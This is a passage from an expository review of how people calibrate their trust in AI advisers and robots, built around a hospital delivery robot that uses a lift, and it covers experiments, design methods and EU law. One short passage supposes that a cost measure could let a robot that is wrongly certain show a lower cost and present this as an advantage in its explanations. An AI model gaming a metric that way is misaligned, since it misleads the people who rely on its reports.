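The wheelchair experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate current vision-language models are about a robot's abilities. Besides explaining problems, the system advised users on how to get a better view of an object. This advice was right 78% of the time, and the researchers think poor spatial reasoning caused many of the errors. They did not test whether the model could identify its own wrong answers. This matters because users get no warning of a wrong explanation if it sounds as confident as a right one.

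When the drive-inspection robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left that case for the person to check. The researchers varied how confident the robot had to be to judge a case itself, but they evaluated its explanations, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

The cost measure is also a problem. It increased each time the robot was uncertain during a run, so a run with no uncertainty had a cost of 0. A robot that was wrongly certain about everything would therefore have a lower measured cost than a careful one, and could present this as an advantage in its explanations.

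Pagliarani and colleagues propose a stricter method for physical safety. Before each action, the robot predicts a lower limit for its safety margin, such as how far the contact force will stay below the level that could hurt someone. It acts only if this limit is above zero, and otherwise uses a safe alternative. If designers accept a 5% error rate, the actual margin should fall below the predicted limit in at most 10 of 200 test trials. The robot is overconfident if the margin falls below the limit in 30 of them.

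This is a proposal, and passing such a test would give little evidence about conditions the trials left out. If the hospital tested the robot only at night, it would still need to test during visiting hours.

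## Design methods that bring trust into line with reliability

A robot's estimate of its own chances of success helps the nurse only if she sees it at the right moment and acts on it. Designers can change what she sees, whether she makes up her mind before or after the robot advises her, and what she learns before she first uses it. A method works if it improves her discrimination, rather than only making her rely on the robot more, or less, in every case.

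### The overall record

In the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, attempts to improve calibration had mixed results. Reliability figures that changed with the system's performance worked better than a fixed figure. Several displays of uncertainty improved calibration, though some also increased workload. Explanations helped in some experiments but not in others.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that about half of the 65 papers they reviewed tried to make the system more transparent, and most of the results supported this approach. But methods that improved people's trust often did not improve how well the person and machine performed together.

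Weak measurement limits both reviews. In Mehrotra et al.'s sample, only about 26% of the studies used behavioural measures, and nearly 20% combined them with questionnaires. A third of the user studies measured trust just once. The settings were also artificial. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two papers on medicine, and in Mehrotra et al.'s review just one experiment had a physically risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries. A hospital can therefore learn fairly little from these studies about nurses' trust in a robot they have worked with for six months.

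### Reliability and confidence displays

The simplest display is the system's overall success rate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the AI did about as well as usual on these questions, they would have scored far higher by accepting all its answers. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered their odds of switching by about 42%.

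An overall accuracy figure can still change how much people rely on a system. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI's actual accuracy never changed, but people followed it more when the experimenters quoted a higher figure. A false figure may not mislead people for long. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people soon disregarded one and relied on what they saw. But even a true overall figure cannot help people tell the system's correct answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same for every case.

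Showing a confidence figure for each case could in principle bring trust into line with reliability, but the results are disappointing. Three face-matching studies showed people the AI's similarity score for the two faces, and the score did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but the difference was small (5.88 against 5.68 out of 7 in the group without explanations).

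Cautious wording has a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but no more accurate. Jessica Bo and colleagues compared three other methods in an experiment with 400 people: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes the results to suggest that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and that added friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

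One reason is that a warning is useful only to someone with a better alternative. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. But if the robot reports a low chance of success in the lift, the nurse can carry the sample herself, and she hardly ever loses one. Confidence displays may therefore help users of the delivery robot more than they have helped users of AI advisers, although none of these experiments tested that.

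### Explanations attached to advice

Designers need to know whether a system's explanations help people catch its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI looked at the photographs and technical details of each car and gave an overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation. Regardless of who saw an explanation, half were shown what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone.

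| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |

Explanations led people to follow more of the right advice, and the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%. But explanations did not detectably help people tell right advice from wrong, because the slight increase in the gap between how often they followed each could easily be due to chance. Separate verdicts made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. The best of the four groups, which had both explanations and separate verdicts, was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% people could have expected by accepting every verdict without either display.

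People took agreement between the separate verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, while disagreement changed their decisions little. Relying on agreement looks like a mistake only because Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. In an ordinary system, agreement between two sources may be good evidence, so people may reasonably have expected the same here.

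Explanations seem to work better when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The nurse can check a live picture of an empty lift in a second, but judging a paragraph about the robot's route planner would take her more time than the trip justifies.

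### Making people decide first

Another method is to hide the advice until the person has recorded her own answer to compare it with. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. Eighty decided before seeing the AI's advice, 80 saw the advice first, and 80 had no AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate but plausible error.

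| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Those who decided first were better at telling right advice from wrong. They adopted right advice 39 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 19 points for the others.

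Whether the method pays depends on how often the advice is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong half of the time, far more than most hospitals would tolerate. If we apply the observed rates to an adviser with reliability *r*, deciding first changes accuracy by

16.2 × (1 − *r*) − 1.0 × *r*

percentage points. The result is positive while *r* is below about 0.94. That limit is uncertain, because the loss under right advice could be as large as about 12 points, which would bring the limit down to about 0.57.

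The face-matching experiments fit this arithmetic. Their AI was right 92.5% of the time, and at that accuracy the formula predicts a gain of only 0.3 points. In the first of three preregistered experiments, 80 people saw the advice automatically in half of the trials and had to ask for it in the other half. They asked about a quarter of the time, and tended to follow the advice when they did. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Kokje and colleagues also tried showing similarity scores on request, and showing advice only after someone made a decision that conflicted with it. Neither improved overall accuracy.

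Other results are mixed as well. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of this kind all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people also often found the versions that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome, so a nurse who has to fill in a form before every trip will probably find a way round it.

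### Warnings when trust seems too high

A system can instead give a cue only when the person seems to be relying on it wrongly. Okamura and Yamada tested this in a task where people looked for potholes with an automated aid. A cue appeared when someone used the aid while its accuracy was low or ignored it while its accuracy was high. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people who got these cues did better than people who saw the aid's performance all the time. Mehrotra and colleagues review work on automated driving in which warnings and encouragement matched to the driver's trust cut the time drivers spent overtrusting or undertrusting the car by about 40%. They add that such cues did not always improve joint performance.

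These results are better evidence of improved reliance than most, because the help varied with the situation. The hard part is the trigger. *CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a test system, compares an estimate of the person's trust, *H*, with an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, *M*. If *H* − *M* exceeds a set limit, the person gets a warning and the language model behind the system gets new instructions. If we treat both as probabilities of success and set the limit at 0.1, the rule gives these results for a routine sample, where the robot is worth using above 0.9:

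| Lift | *H* | *M* | Gap | Warning? | Would she use the robot wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ride | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| After partial repairs | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 | No | Yes |
| Very crowded | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Yes | No |

The gap in the second row is small but leads to a bad decision, while the larger gap in the third row is harmless. Designers could avoid both errors by warning only when *H* and *M* fall on opposite sides of the threshold for the load. Okamura and Yamada's trigger is even simpler because it uses only what the person has done and how well the machine is currently working, with no estimate of trust.

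### Training that shows failures

Through training, people can learn in advance where a system fails. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment with two automated cars, one less capable than the other. Information about what a car could and could not do reduced accidents in the less capable car. It also raised trust in both cars, so better-informed people do not necessarily trust a machine less.

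Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to assess which failure patterns are worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of the system's errors that a pattern accounts for, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the pattern divided by the number of right ones. They count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means at least one in three answers is wrong.

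The delivery robot's failures in the lift make a good lesson by the first measure. If the robot makes nine corridor trips for every lift ride, 100 trips produce about 1.8 failures in the corridor and 2 in the lift, so the lift accounts for 53% of failures. The lift's error ratio is 2 failures to 8 successes, or 0.25, which is below the cut-off of 0.5. But the right cut-off depends on the stakes, as Stringham and colleagues point out. If the robot is worth using above a success rate of *t*, people need to know about any pattern with an error ratio above (1 − *t*)/*t*. That is 0.5 for clean linen and 0.11 for a routine sample, so nurses should learn to keep samples, but not linen, out of the lift.

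Some systems have fewer error patterns that people can be taught. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo had five patterns that met the cut-off, and they covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a person who learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for most of GPT-4o's errors.

In the user study, training made people better at anticipating when the model would fail, but did not make the team more accurate. This can happen when someone knows not to use the model for a problem but cannot solve it herself. Anticipating failures is closer to discrimination than team accuracy is, and it should also lead to better results for the nurse, who can do the job by hand.

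People also need to learn the outcome after they rely on a system. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants never learned the right answers. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row then persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. In a companion experiment with feedback, participants adjusted to how reliable the assistant was.

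### First sessions and readable motion

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that people should experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. In structured first sessions, users would see where the robot works and where it fails, and trainers would compare users' expectations with what it can do. The comparison would separate overestimates from underestimates, because they call for different remedies. In the paper's example, a robot hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. If she expects the robot to use more force than it does, she can be given a demonstration.

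The paper proposes this but reports no trial of it. It also cites a finding that people obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable. Because people's opinions of a robot may not predict what they do, a first training session should end with them making some decisions.

The same framework covers what people can learn from a robot's movements. Motion is *predictable* if someone who knows the goal would expect that path. It is *legible* if someone who does not know the goal can work it out early. For a path of *N* steps, the framework defines

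predictability = (1/*N*) × log *p*(path | goal, situation),

where *p* is the probability that an observer would give to the path. Higher values, closer to zero, mean a better match with expectations. Legibility starts from the probability ℓ(*t*) that the observer gives to the robot's true goal after watching it until time *t*:

legibility = ∫ *w*(*t*) ℓ(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *w*(*t*) falls over time, so a path scores higher if it reveals the goal early.

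Suppose the robot comes down a corridor towards the lift on its left and a storeroom on its right. It can drive down the middle and turn at the end, or swing left at once. With invented probabilities for three steps, and weights of 3, 2 and 1, the two paths compare like this:

| | Expected step, given the goal | Belief that it is going to the lift | Predictability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
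| Down the middle, then turn | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.95 | −0.22 | 0.61 |
| Swing left at once | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | −0.61 | 0.86 |

The early swing shows people sooner where the robot is going, but it surprises those who already knew. The better motion depends on who is watching. Visitors in the corridor, who do not know the goal, would benefit from legible motion, while a porter who walks with the robot every day would prefer predictable motion.

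To estimate *p*, designers could collect examples of the motion people would choose and record when people correct the robot. Neither quality makes the robot more reliable. A robot can head legibly for the lift and then get stuck in the doors. But if the nurse sees early that it is taking a sample to the lift, she has time to stop it.

### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses over-reliance directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and the known circumstances that can affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the right training and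 authority. Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, though knowing this does not tell people how well the system works.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, comes close to requiring legibility. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves by itself must communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way operators can understand. Manufacturers must also reduce hazards by design first, then add protection, and only then inform users of any remaining risks.

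Whether a delivery robot falls under the high-risk rules depends on its functions, such as whether AI controls its safety. The rules take effect at different times for different products. Neither law sets a test of whether people rely on a machine more when it is right than when it is wrong. A manufacturer could meet the duty to inform by printing the lift's success rate in a manual, even if no nurse reads it.

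Technical standards for industrial robots cover physical harm in more detail, limiting the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. Voluntary guidelines from companies cover trust, but according to Mehrotra and colleagues, most aim to increase it. The exception they found is Google's *PAIR Guidebook*, which advises designers to tell users what a system cannot do and to consider what happens if users trust a wrong result.

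### Should designers aim at trust at all?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the focus on calibrated trust leads researchers to study the wrong decision. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well calibrated, but that did not make her decision good. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

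They argue, first, that relying on advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule or take small, reversible steps. Second, calibration needs a correct answer to compare the advice with, and it takes the person's goals and options as fixed. Many real decisions have no such answer, and an AI may change what the person wants. Third, AI could help people choose a strategy or work out what their goals and options are. Researchers miss all of this if they measure only whether people accept a recommendation.

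Benk and Sokol rightly argue that trust calibration needs more than better mathematics. Ziyang Guo and colleagues have used decision theory to define good reliance, with known values for each outcome. Benk and Sokol respond that this approach works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

A better reply is that users still have to judge how far to trust the tool at every level Benk and Sokol describe. If a tool lists the hiker's options, she has to judge whether it tends to leave any out. If it recommends waiting for the fog to clear, she has to judge how well it forecasts fog. Calibration is harder to measure at these levels, but she needs it just as much. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object to using it as a general-purpose method.

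The nurse's choice is well defined because the sample either arrives or doesn't, and the hospital can count how often it does. They have in mind decisions that no reliability figure will settle, such as whether the ward should have a robot at all, or more porters, or a laboratory on the same floor.

### Choosing methods for the lift

In the earlier self-assessment example, the robot had a 95% success rate on half of its lift rides and 65% on the rest. Suppose the hospital's engineers find that the lift was quiet on the rides with the 95% rate and crowded on the others. With the usual values for a routine sample, a quiet ride is worth 7.5 on average, a crowded ride −7.5 and a trip by hand 5.

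If the nurse sends a share *x* of the quiet-lift samples and a share *y* of the crowded-lift samples with the robot, 100 samples are worth

500 + 125*x* − 625*y*.

| What she does | *x* | *y* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Halves her use after a general warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Carries everything because the display shows 80% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Mostly follows a display that separates quiet from crowded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 550 |
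| Always follows that display | 1 | 0 | 625 |

The robot improves on carrying everything by hand only if *x* is more than five times *y*. Two groups in earlier studies fell well short of this ratio. Yan's participants who decided first adopted right advice about 2.5 times as often as wrong advice, and the people who saw explanations of car prices did so only 1.2 times as often. Judging whether a lift is full is easier than the judgements those people made, so the nurse may do better, but the hospital should not count on a display or a prompt alone.

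Design should start with the robot. Engineers can program it to refuse a crowded lift when it carries a sample, and to ask for someone to ride along or for a nurse to take the sample. This follows the Machinery Regulation, which puts design first and information last. The problem then moves to the robot's sensors, which have to meet the same five-to-one standard when they distinguish quiet lifts from crowded ones.

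The next methods help the nurse tell when the robot is reliable and when it isn't. When she loads a sample, the screen should show the robot's record in the lift's current conditions, with a live picture so she can quickly check them. In a first session, she should watch the robot try to use a crowded lift while carrying empty tubes. Over five rides, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. After each trip, she should get a short message saying whether the sample arrived.

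The hospital can leave out a friendlier face, because it would raise trust in the robot as much when the lift is crowded as when it is quiet. A decide-first prompt on every trip would take more time than it saved, but it may be worth using in the rare cases when a nurse wants to overrule the robot's refusal.

The hospital should then try the new arrangement in alternate weeks and count *x* and *y*, regardless of how much the nurses say they trust the robot. If both rise, the hospital should take the robot out of the lift and let people carry the samples.
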